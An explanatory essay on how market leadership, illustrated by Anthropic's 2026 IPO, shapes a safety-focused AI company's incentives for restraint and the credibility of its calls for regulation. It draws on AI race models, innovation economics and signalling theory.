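# How market leadership changes a safety-focused AI company's incentives and credibility

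## How a company founded on caution came to lead the market

A safety-focused developer is an artificial intelligence (AI) company that says a main reason it exists is to reduce the dangers of advanced AI. These dangers range from misuse, such as using a model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, to the loss of human control over AI systems. The two best-known safety-focused developers are OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which began in 2015, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which seven former OpenAI employees started in 2021. Yet both companies build frontier models, which are among the most capable at a given time, and both have at some point led the market. A market leader may be at or near the top in model capability, revenue or market value, and a company can lead in one without leading in the others.

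In November 2026 Anthropic held the largest initial public offering (IPO) on record. The listing gave new urgency to the older questions of whether a company in that position can call for restraint and still be believed, and whether success weakens or strengthens its own reasons for holding back.

### Why the founders built what they feared

The founders of both companies assumed that somebody would build powerful AI in any case. In December 2015 Sam Altman, Elon Musk and a group of researchers set up OpenAI as a nonprofit laboratory, reasoning that an organisation without shareholders should be among the first to build such systems. Large models then proved to cost far more than donors could give, so in 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm to take investment, mainly from Microsoft. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, made OpenAI the most prominent AI company in the world within months.

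By then some of OpenAI's senior staff had left. Former employees interviewed for *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) said that the group around the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei left mainly because they thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly, and did not trust those leaders with such a powerful technology. Some said that personal conflict between Altman and Dario Amodei also played a part. Anthropic had a safety team before it had a product. Most of its early recruits came from the small field of AI safety research, and many came from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good.

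Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, trained as a biologist and says he moved into AI in 2014 because he expected it to speed up medicine. He soon came to think the risks were serious enough to question whether to work in the field at all. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, what safeguards they add, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, so people were wrong to treat it as fixed. He concluded that a careful company could make its own models safer and, by example, other companies' models too, leaving the world at less risk than if the company did not exist.

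This comparative claim depends on three conditions, any of which could be false. The first is that others would build the technology anyway; if not, abstaining would be safer. The second is that careful methods spread to rivals. The third is that the company's example does more good than its work does harm by speeding up the whole field. This last condition matters far more for the market leader than for a small laboratory in fourth place.

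Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its share sale, describes the company as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects a majority of the directors. A special share gives the founders just over half of the votes on most other matters.

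Anthropic trailed both OpenAI and Google for several years under this structure. Its standing changed largely because it sold models for writing computer code. Quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* (2026). By then the company, founded by seven people, had more than 5,000 employees.

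### How far ahead Anthropic is

At the end of 2026, Anthropic arguably leads in model quality, revenue and market value, though each claim is open to dispute.

Model rankings change within months. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 impressed reviewers on its release in June 2026. The technology analyst Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, reported that it made both OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8 feel "small and dumb". But by October the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, was reporting that users had disliked several of Anthropic's Opus models and that OpenAI's Astra was impressive. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first, when run at its highest setting. Thompson's and Mowshowitz's assessments are personal judgements, and Thompson remarks that it has become hard to evaluate models objectively on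 anything except coding. Still, together with the ranking, they suggest that no company in this market has stayed clearly ahead for long.

The revenue figures look firmer. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.2 billion in the first half of 2026, against $4.6 billion in all of 2025. Mowshowitz gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone, up 45% in three months, but he calls this a weak result beside OpenAI's. The two companies' published totals do not show which of them sells more, because both sell partly through partners and have counted those sales differently.

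The same accounts include a loss of $104 billion in the first nine months of the year, according to Stan's report, but much of it was a one-off charge, so it is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Mowshowitz attributes about $80 billion of losses to notes that Anthropic had to revalue as its shares rose, and he finds that the company's cash flow was positive in the first half. Anthropic's spending commitments are a better guide to its incentives. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter rate. A company with obligations of that size needs to keep growing quickly, whatever its founders think about how fast AI should be developed.

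Published reports disagree most about market value. Anthropic (2026) confirmed that it sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Trading began on 19 November, and the reported values for the first two days range from $1.3 trillion to $2 trillion, partly because the share price moved and partly because reports counted different sets of shares. The table shows the number of shares each report implies, calculated by dividing the reported value by the share price at the time. Its figures come from Gulf News, ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026), and Dina's *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

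| Moment | Share price | Reported value | Implied number of shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion | 18 billion | Gulf News |
| First trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | 18 billion | ABC News |
| Close, 19 November | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | 18 billion | ABC News |
| Close, 19 November | $97 | $1.3 trillion | 13.4 billion | Bhuiyan |
| Close, 20 November | $88.91 | $1.6 trillion | 18 billion | Dina |

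The larger count is "fully diluted", meaning that it includes employees' stock options and restricted shares. The smaller one probably leaves most of these out. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) described the same split before the listing, when a single proposed price range produced headlines from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. Mixing the two counts can also make a fall in the shares look worse than it was. Nolan reports that the company closed its first day at about $1.76 trillion and slipped "closer to" $1 trillion by 28 November. A value of $1 trillion implies a share price near $56 on the larger count and near $75 on the smaller one, so part of the apparent drop may be due to a change of method.

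OpenAI plans to list in 2027, so it has no public share price to compare with these numbers. Private trades in July 2026 implied valuations of $1.2 trillion for Anthropic and $908 billion for OpenAI. *Anthropic hits a $1.2T valuation, overtaking OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) noted that hardly anyone was willing to sell Anthropic shares, which makes these prices weak evidence. By December OpenAI had lowered its target and was seeking a private valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). Anthropic is worth more than that on the fully diluted share count, but the two may be close on the smaller count.

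### Motive, belief and two kinds of restraint

Leading the market could change a company's incentives and, separately, whether outsiders believe what it says about its motives. Suppose Anthropic's leaders are exactly as worried about AI as they were in 2021. Outsiders cannot observe this, but they can see that these leaders now have shareholders and that many of the policies they recommend would also suit a company in first place. At the listing, Amodei said that the new money "only strengthens our resolve to do the right thing", as Gulf News reported. Both an honest and a cynical chief executive would say this, so listeners can infer almost nothing from it about his motives. A company's motives may also drift while its good reputation lasts for years.

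How market leadership changes a company's incentives and credibility depends on the kind of restraint. Unilateral restraint means a company slows, delays or limits its own work whatever its rivals do. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it announced Mythos Preview but declined to release it to the public, citing the model's skill at breaking into computer systems. Coordinated restraint means limits that bind all the leading companies, by agreement or by law.

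A company that holds back alone loses sales and may lose its market position, and the more valuable that position is, the more it stands to lose. Limits on every company hurt the leader less, since they may leave the ranking unchanged. Success therefore seems likely to weaken the motive for unilateral restraint and could strengthen the motive for coordinated restraint. Unilateral restraint would be more credible, however, because giving up sales is hard to fake, while people may suspect a market leader that calls for common rules of trying to keep its rivals behind.

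Anthropic has committed on its own to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will adopt pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, only if the rest of the industry does.

### Three views of what leadership does

Amodei thinks a successful company with good safety practices leads its rivals to copy them, a theory he calls the race to the top. He says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. The pressure on rivals comes through ordinary markets, above all the market for staff. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the new recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that after a few such conversations those companies become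 much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. He thinks a leading company can pull others upward "with more force", though a company further back can do it too. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling this tension. The theory works only if the upward pull outweighs the acceleration. The recruiting stories are first-hand evidence of a pull, but Amodei has a stake in the matter, and the stories don't show which effect is larger.

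Critics among current and former staff accept much of this premise but worry about where it leads. If Anthropic can do good only from the front, it has a duty to stay there, and that duty can excuse one compromise after another, such as an earlier release or a weaker promise, because each seems small beside the harm of letting a less careful rival lead. The three former employees and two other people familiar with the company who spoke to Nolan said that it had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned in September 2026 over safety, joined more than a hundred protesters outside the headquarters on the day of the listing. They wanted a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their more capable successors. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its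 rivals without recursive self-improvement, which makes the case for staying ahead on commercial grounds. The five people who spoke to Nolan, most of them former staff, are a small and self-selected group, and from inside the company a real duty to keep up would look much the same as a convenient excuse. A record of giving up advantages would distinguish the two, and Amodei writes that Anthropic has many times sacrificed revenue or a good part of its commercial lead for the mission.

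The harshest outside criticism comes from people once considered allies. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". Thompson has some sympathy for the cynics who see Anthropic's warnings as marketing. Like them, he asks why, if Mythos was so dangerous, Anthropic released Fable, a version of it with guardrails, two months later, and then fought a government order that restricted access to both. His answer is partly economic. Companies that build models quickly lose their advantage to cheap imitations, and the lasting profits usually go to whoever deals directly with the user, so a company in Anthropic's position has good reason to release its best work. But he finds Anthropic's justification unusual. He argues that because the company believes in its own commitment to safety, it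 feels entitled to pursue its business interests aggressively and even to defy the government. Evidence of the founders' sincerity does not answer this criticism, because Thompson is not accusing them of hypocrisy. His argument also does not depend on the dangers being invented. He is willing to accept that Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws and that the cautious release was justified.

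## Economic models of whether a leader has more reason to hold back

Thompson complains that Anthropic's faith in its own good intentions makes it compete harder. Economic theory contains a similar argument. A company that fears a rival's victory loses more than profit if it falls behind, so it has an extra reason to hurry. But a leader also has some room to slow down before anyone overtakes it. Economists' models of races show how a few quantities determine which effect is larger.

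### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

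Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The leader would like to be safe, but if it takes too many precautions, the second team can win by taking fewer. If the leader's safety level is s, the second team has to set its own just below s − Δ to win. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, which is also its expected payoff. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s and the second team values that outcome at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. The second team gains nothing by undercutting the leader as long as s − Δ ≤ s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of Δ/e without being undercut, or complete safety once its lead is as large as the enmity.

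With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity falls to 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.6, and with enmity at 0.3 or below, the leader takes no risks. In this model, a team becomes more careful in proportion to its lead, so a team with a tiny lead takes almost as many risks as a team with none.

A firm can have enmity towards its rivals without bearing them ill will. If it expects them to be careless or to misuse a powerful AI, it will put a low value on their success, which has the same effect in the formula as spite. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", which amounts to high enmity towards one group of competitors. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes the same mechanism among governments, where fear of what a winner could do with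 a decisive advantage might "drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners".

For a company like Anthropic, it matters that the effect of a team's enmity depends on what the teams know about their capabilities. When everyone knows who is ahead, the second team's temptation to cut safety limits the leader's safety, so the follower's enmity is the one that matters. Armstrong and colleagues give all teams the same enmity, so their model does not show whose enmity matters. A team's own enmity, or distrust of its rivals, directly affects its choice when nobody knows anyone's capability. Suppose n teams have capabilities spread evenly between 0 and µ. If a team with safety level s and enmity e cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by ε in the 1/n of cases where the team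 would have won anyway. The two effects balance at s = µ/(e × n). With two teams, µ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and if their enmity halves they choose complete safety. A distrustful company that cannot tell how far ahead it is will therefore take risks that a more trusting one would not.

With the same two teams at full enmity, the chance of disaster rises from 50% when they know nothing about each other to 67% when they know everything. Armstrong and colleagues call this surprising. It seems to favour secrecy, but the teams in their model choose a safety level once and cannot react afterwards.

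### What newer models add

In the 2013 model, the more capable team always wins. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a lead raises the probability of winning along a smooth curve but doesn't guarantee a win. Each of its two players either observes a moratorium, with a safety level of 1, or races at a lower level, 0.85 in the main case. At that level, racing against a rival that has paused improves a player's odds as much as an extra lead of 0.15. The loser's payoff falls by the size of the "winner's advantage", which works much like enmity.

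A clear leader that pauses for safety gives up a modest part of its chance of winning, while a player in a close contest gives up most of its chance. Suppose that the model's uncertainty parameter is 0.1, a value chosen here only for illustration. If two players are level and one pauses while the other races, the one that pauses wins 18% of the time. A frontrunner with a lead of 0.3 that pauses while its rival races wins 82% of the time, compared with 95% if it also races.

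*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment and respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, which is slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is no danger while safety knowledge can handle the better of the two firms' models. Once that model gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible, and it generally becomes more likely the further ahead the model gets. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

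If the hazard from racing is below (1 − g) × (α − β), restraint cannot last, because either firm does better by racing. If the hazard is above (1 − g) × α, a leader at the limit of safety does better by slowing down for a while, even against a rival that never slows. Between these thresholds, racing and restraint can each be self-sustaining, and each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

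Fudenberg and Koh work through a case of this middle kind, in which the thresholds are 0.5 and 1 and the hazard is 0.9. The leader is at the limit of what is safe, and its rival is slightly behind. Racing at once is worth 0.3448 to the leader, measured against its current profits. If the leader slows until the rival draws level, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396. If both firms instead keep to the safe pace after drawing level, the same formulas give the leader about 0.370. The leader's fear of disaster is the same in both cases, so its choice depends on what it expects the follower to do.

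These firms care only about their own profits, and Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint is easier to sustain if they also care about losses to society. They also find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can temporarily hide new capabilities before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. This is the opposite of the 2013 result, in which knowing about a rival was dangerous because firms moved only once and the knowledge only increased the temptation to undercut. When firms move repeatedly, that knowledge also lets them detect cheating and respond to it.

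In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three identical laboratories that compete for a commercial prize and share the risk of catastrophe. Under a rule that binds all three, a laboratory accepts another month of delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard, a running total of risk, by at least 0.0025. A laboratory deciding for itself in the race requires a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much. Nearly all the difference comes from competition for the prize, and the rest arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger it creates. In the model, racing laboratories go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses top human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The common rule lengthens this to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%.

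If only one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. Restraint by one laboratory thus achieves 27% as much as the same restraint by all of them. The figures depend heavily on the 75% starting point, a judgement Gan borrows from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes scenarios of AI development. With a starting point of 25%, the racing laboratory's requirement falls from 0.083 to 0.017, which is still about seven times what the common rule requires.

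Gan's payoff formula also applies to unequal laboratories, though Gan does not study them. When three laboratories are level, an extra month's head start raises a laboratory's expected payoff by 2.5% through better odds of winning. The gain is 2.1% for a laboratory already a year ahead of the other two, and about 0.6% for one three years ahead. On these assumptions a lead weakens the incentive to race, but a one-year lead makes little difference. The leader's greater wealth gives it no extra reason to hold back, because a catastrophe destroys every laboratory's whole stake, so a given rise in risk reduces the expected wealth of rich and poor laboratories by the same proportion.

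*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is rational even for a selfish actor. Racing is usually modelled as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper argues that this model overrates the prize, understates the dangers of speed and ignores how racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, much of the pressure to race comes from mistaken beliefs, which a respected leader might correct. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support for this. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. The results suggest that unsafe choices came from fear of falling behind, the opponent's behaviour and habits formed early in the game, and not from a taste for risk alone. Volunteers in a game may behave very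 differently from two companies worth over a trillion dollars each, but the experiment agrees with the models that the side falling behind is under the most pressure.

### Replacing one's own product and keeping rivals out

Race models treat the prize as fixed, while older economic work asks how much a new product is worth to a firm that already leads. In 1962 Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a monopolist's new product partly replaces sales of its existing one. If the current product earns 100 a year and a better one would earn 150, the monopolist gains only 50 from the improvement, while a newcomer that displaced it would gain the full 150. This is called the replacement effect, and it suggests that a leader has less reason to hurry than its challengers, because many of the customers for its next model already pay for the present one.

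Richard Gilbert and David Newbery replied in 1982 that Arrow had left out what happens if the leader does nothing. If a rival would then introduce the better product, earning 70 and leaving the leader with 40, introducing it first is worth 110 to the leader (150 minus 40) but only 70 to the rival. The leader has more reason to hurry than the rival whenever one dominant firm earns more than two competing firms together, which is usually the case.

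Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, objected that this result depends on a hidden assumption that patents can't be sold. If they can, the firm that is better at research wins the patent and can sell it to whoever values it most. This objection is probably weaker in AI, where a lead consists largely of staff, computing power and unpublished know-how. These are hard to sell separately from the company, and competition authorities might well stop one leading developer from buying another. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum added a separate qualification that when an invention will make the old product nearly worthless and nobody knows how long it will take, the replacement effect dominates and the established firm tries less hard than its challengers.

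Whether Arrow's argument applies to Anthropic depends on how secure its present income is. A monopolist with no challenger in sight can protect an old product by delaying a new one, but delay doesn't help a company whose rival will release a comparable model in a few months, because the old product will lose its value anyway.

In a 2005 model by Philippe Aghion and several co-authors, firms with equally advanced technology have the strongest incentive to innovate, because competition has squeezed their profits and even a small advantage lets them escape it. A firm that is already a step ahead has less to gain from another step. In the simplest version of the model, the leader does no research, because whenever it advances, the follower automatically copies its previous technology and the lead stays the same.

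The market at the end of 2026 looks much more like the level case. In *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) gives Anthropic and OpenAI identical scores for model quality and calls them "neck and neck". In Aghion's terms, Anthropic is under the pressure of a close race and has little of a secure leader's ease.

### A worked example

The different effects fit into one small calculation. A company is deciding whether to delay a model in order to do more safety work. It delays if

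a × S > q × (G + W)

where a is the amount by which the delay cuts the probability of an accident, S is what the company itself would lose in an accident, q is the chance that the delay costs it the lead, and G is the profit from leading. W is the value the company puts on being in front itself instead of a rival, over and above the profit. It is enmity expressed in money. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration, in billions of dollars, though an S of $1,000 billion is of the same order as Anthropic's market value.

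| Case | Benefit of delay | Cost of delay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company cares only about profit: G = 80, q = 10% | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 10% × 80 = 8 | Delay |
| It also values its own leadership: W = 50 | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 10% × 130 = 13 | Go ahead |
| It has a longer lead, so q = 5% | 1% × 1,000 = 10 | 5% × 130 = 6.5 | Delay |
| q is 10% again, but it counts 500 of harm to the world | 1% × 1,500 = 15 | 10% × 130 = 13 | Delay |

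The company that believes in its own mission goes ahead, while the purely selfish one delays. The first company would also delay if it had a longer lead, as Armstrong and colleagues would expect, or if it cared about people outside the company and so gave more weight to the harm from an accident.

But a company that cares about the world will also care about what a rival might do to it, so harm to the world belongs on both sides of the comparison. Let H be the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else, and let d be the increase in the chance of catastrophe if a rival led. The company then delays if a × (S + H) is greater than q × (G + d × H). When H is enormous, as it is for anyone who takes human extinction seriously, the money hardly matters and the test becomes a > q × d. If a is 1% and q is 10%, the company should delay only if it thinks a rival's lead would raise the chance of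 catastrophe by less than 10 percentage points. If q is 5%, the limit is 20 points.

The decision therefore depends on how much more dangerous a company believes the world would be with someone else in the lead. A company can care deeply about humanity and still rush. Nobody can easily check its belief about the danger of another leader, and the company has every reason to want to believe it. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders may each believe that the other company would be more dangerous in the lead. If each thinks the other would add more than 10 points of risk, both go ahead, and at least one of them is wrong.

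W may also be smaller than a company supposes. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points to Amodei's admission that the race to the top also works for a company that is not in front. He thinks better safety practices, which he considers "still woefully inadequate", are not worth speeding up the race to superintelligence.

Success also changes the other terms. A more valuable company has more to lose in an accident, and economists have long asked whether this makes banks more cautious. If S and G grow by the same proportion, the balance between them stays the same, but a fixed W matters less. When S and G are three times as large and the other numbers are the same as in the second row, the comparison is 30 to 29 in favor of delay, so the company delays.

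Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, by contrast, give it less reason to hold back, because large fixed bills make a lost lead more expensive and so raise G in the inequality. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) goes further, arguing that capital committed this way "bets on speed" and prevents the companies from slowing down. That is too strong, because a company can keep selling its existing models while it delays the next one.

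### Spending a lead on safety

If a longer lead reduces what a company loses by being cautious, the company might deliberately build one up so that it can later stop or slow its work on new capabilities, move computing power to safety research, and resume before its rivals catch up. AI safety researchers call this "burning the lead". It is perhaps the best argument a safety-focused developer has for wanting to be ahead, since a lead it never uses this way does little except speed up other developers.

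Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans by how much political will they require. Strong international cooperation might provide ten years for safety work, and action by the United States government one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company acting largely on its own would use a lead of two to nine months to make its AI systems trustworthy enough to take over the safety work. Greenblatt concedes that the result might be "janky". The equivalent plan in *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* allows for a lead of one to twelve months and assumes that the company will be biased towards proceeding. This plan "doesn't ensure a high degree of safety" because its resources are too small.

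A leader may have more time than these figures suggest. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, studies two countries, one six months behind the other. The follower initially gets about four fifths of its progress by absorbing ideas from the leader, and it has fewer left to absorb as the gap closes. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs twelve months to catch up instead of six. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the AI Futures Project's estimate that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, and allows a regulator about a year of delay.

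This extra time depends on the follower having much less computing power. When Gan assumes that both companies have the same amount, the follower catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12. That assumption fits Anthropic and OpenAI better, since their computing commitments are broadly similar in size by Parekh's count. However, the 4.4-month figure still assumes a six-month lead, which neither company clearly has.

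Gan's equations also give a rough estimate of how much 4.4 months of safety research would reduce the danger. In that model, safety knowledge lowers the danger at every later stage of development. At the usual level of spending, 4.4 months of research would cut the later hazard by about 32%, or by about 56% if the company moved all its research computing into safety. Neither figure includes the risk from models that remain in use during the delay, or any risk from rivals. Both also depend on the AI Futures Project's judgement about how much good a year of caution would do, which nobody has been able to test. They do suggest that a short lead is worth using for safety research, but that much of the danger would remain.

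A company may also fail to notice when its lead has gone, because its rivals keep their best models private for a time. This matters for Anthropic's published safety policy. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), the company promised in an early 2026 revision to delay dangerous work "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". The condition closely follows the logic of the models, because it frees the company to proceed as its lead shrinks and it has more to lose by delaying. It also means the promise lapses when the race is closest, which is when Armstrong and colleagues expect the most dangerous choices.

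Amodei said in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that the industry had to slow down, and in November Anthropic slowed slightly. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that the company had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. Pre-training is the first and usually the most expensive stage of building a model. *AI竞速“踩刹车”！Anthropic、OpenAI掌门人齐发声* (2026), from the Chinese finance portal 金融界, says the delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if progress is too slow. Amodei wanted the time for alignment work and for protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. He said no accident had prompted the decision.

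Anthropic's shares rose more than 15% that day. Investors were also expecting news of a discovery in cryptography, so the rise does not show that they welcomed the delay, but they evidently did not think it would make the company lose its position. The six-week delay is shorter than the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C, but it is still a real risk for a company about even with its main competitor, unless its leaders expect that competitor to slow down as well.

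## When people believe a company that asks for restraint: models and experiments

When Anthropic put off training its next model for at least six weeks, outsiders could see the delay but not the reason for it. They had to infer the leaders' likely motives from what the company did and what it stood to gain or lose. Economists and psychologists have studied this kind of inference for decades, mostly about politicians, job applicants and public speakers.

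A statement is poor evidence of motives if the speaker gives up nothing by making it. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that such "cheap talk" carries less information the further apart the speaker's and the listener's interests are. A hiker can trust a villager's advice about which path is safe, because both want to avoid an accident. Someone buying a used car learns little from asking the dealer whether it runs well, because dealers give the same answer about good cars and bad ones. A company's declaration that it cares about safety is weak evidence for much the same reason.

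A costly signal is an act that reveals a motive because someone without that motive would find it too expensive. The act doesn't have to be ruinous, but it has to cost an insincere company more than it brings in. Suppose a company can delay a model at a cost of C in lost profit. The delay earns it a reputation for sincerity, worth R in easier recruiting, loyal customers and friendlier officials. A sincere company also values the extra safety for its own sake, at M. The self-interested company delays only if R is greater than C, while the sincere one delays if R + M is greater than C. The delay therefore tells the two apart only if

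R < C < R + M

If C is $10 billion, M is $6 billion and the reputation is worth $5 billion, only the sincere company delays, because M and the reputation together are worth $11 billion to it, which is more than C. Outsiders can then tell the two companies apart. If the reputation is worth $12 billion, both companies delay and outsiders learn nothing. If it is worth $3 billion, neither delays.

Success raises both C and R. A market leader loses more sales by waiting, which should make its delays more convincing. But a reputation that adds 1% to the share price of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $15 billion, nearly as much as Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. R also grows when people are more impressed by a sacrifice, which makes the same sacrifice more attractive to a company that cares only about profit.

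Even a warning can hurt the company that issues it. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) reports some executives' view that such warnings are sincere, and points out that they could backfire if they lead voters to demand regulation. That would harm a company that opposes regulation, but not one that says it wants it.

### The advocate nobody expected

*When Does it Take a Nixon to Go to China?* (Cukierman and Tommasi, 1995) explains why voters sometimes trust a policy more when it comes from a politician they expected to oppose it. Richard Nixon had been a fierce anti-communist for two decades before he opened relations with communist China. In the model, a politician knows something voters do not, such as whether giving up land would bring peace. Voters know which way the politician leans and take that into account when they judge the policy.

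The simplest version, which carries over easily to AI, has three possible states of the world. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI is far more dangerous than the public believes, a 20% chance that it is far less dangerous, and a 60% chance that the public is about right. A company knows which is true and can propose strict limits, looser rules than today's, or nothing. People will back strict limits only if they think the first case is more likely than not.

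A company known to favour caution would ask for strict limits whether the danger were high or ordinary. Its request therefore raises the public's belief in high danger only from 20% to 25% (0.2 divided by 0.8), and the public rejects it, even when the company is right. A company known to favour speed would ask for strict limits only if the danger were high, so its request raises that belief to 100% and the public agrees.

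This result holds only if the company that favors speed is biased enough to keep quiet in ordinary times, but not so biased that it would keep quiet in an emergency. The proposal also has to be drastic. In Cukierman and Tommasi's model of two parties competing for office, moderate right-wing policies still come mostly from the right, and only rare, extreme ones are more likely to come from the left. The politician in the model must also carry out the proposal after winning, whereas a company that calls for a new law can carry on as before unless and until the law passes.

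The historical evidence is suggestive. President Carlos Menem of Argentina, whose Peronist party had long stood for populism and protection from foreign trade, carried out sweeping free-market reforms and kept his supporters. Cukierman and Tommasi also cite John Williamson and Stephan Haggard's comparison of 13 market reform episodes. Right-wing governments carried out the reforms in only three, and two of those were military dictatorships, which did not have to persuade voters. But the count does not show that voters' beliefs were the reason, because left-wing governments may simply have been in office when a crisis left no alternative.

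The model implies opposite conclusions about Anthropic depending on what people expect of the company. Someone who knows it as a group of worried researchers would expect it to call for limits, and would learn more from the call about the researchers' temperament than about AI. Someone who sees a fast-growing business with enormous computing bills might expect it to want speed, and would find the same call striking. Anthropic's success has made its warnings more believable to this second person, but only if the limits would actually hurt the company.

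### Rules that suit the leader

A dominant firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models this in a market with one large firm and a fringe of small ones. The small firms' costs help set the market price, so the price rises when their costs do. The large firm gains if the price rises more than its own average cost does. Suppose a rule adds $2 to a small firm's cost of serving one more customer and 50 cents to the large firm's average cost per customer. If the price then rises by $1.20, the large firm earns 70 cents more from each customer without winning any new ones.

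Salop and Scheffman write that mandatory product standards can be "virtually costless" to the firm that benefits from them. They contrast this with a price war, in which the large firm has to lose money first and hope to recover it later. A company's support for such a standard is therefore a weak signal, because the company gives up almost nothing by asking for it.

Safety testing is mostly a fixed cost for each AI model. If a required test cost $50 million, it would take 0.3% of Anthropic's quarterly revenue, but 25% of the revenue of a start-up that earned $200 million that quarter. Some small developers would leave the market, and others would never enter it. The test would give Anthropic little advantage over OpenAI or Google, which can afford it just as easily. But Salop and Scheffman also show that a cost that falls equally on every company can raise the whole industry's profits, if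 newcomers cannot easily enter and customers keep buying at higher prices. So even if all the largest AI companies supported a rule, their support would not prove that the rule would hurt them.

Support for a regulation often has both a moral and a commercial motive. The economist Bruce Yandle, in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), recalls reviewing proposed federal regulations and finding, to his surprise, that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of costly rules. He compares them to bootleggers who support laws that close bars on Sundays. Baptists support these laws because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support them because customers will have nowhere else to buy alcohol. The Baptists give the law its public justification, both groups gain, and officials are happy because the law is easy to administer.

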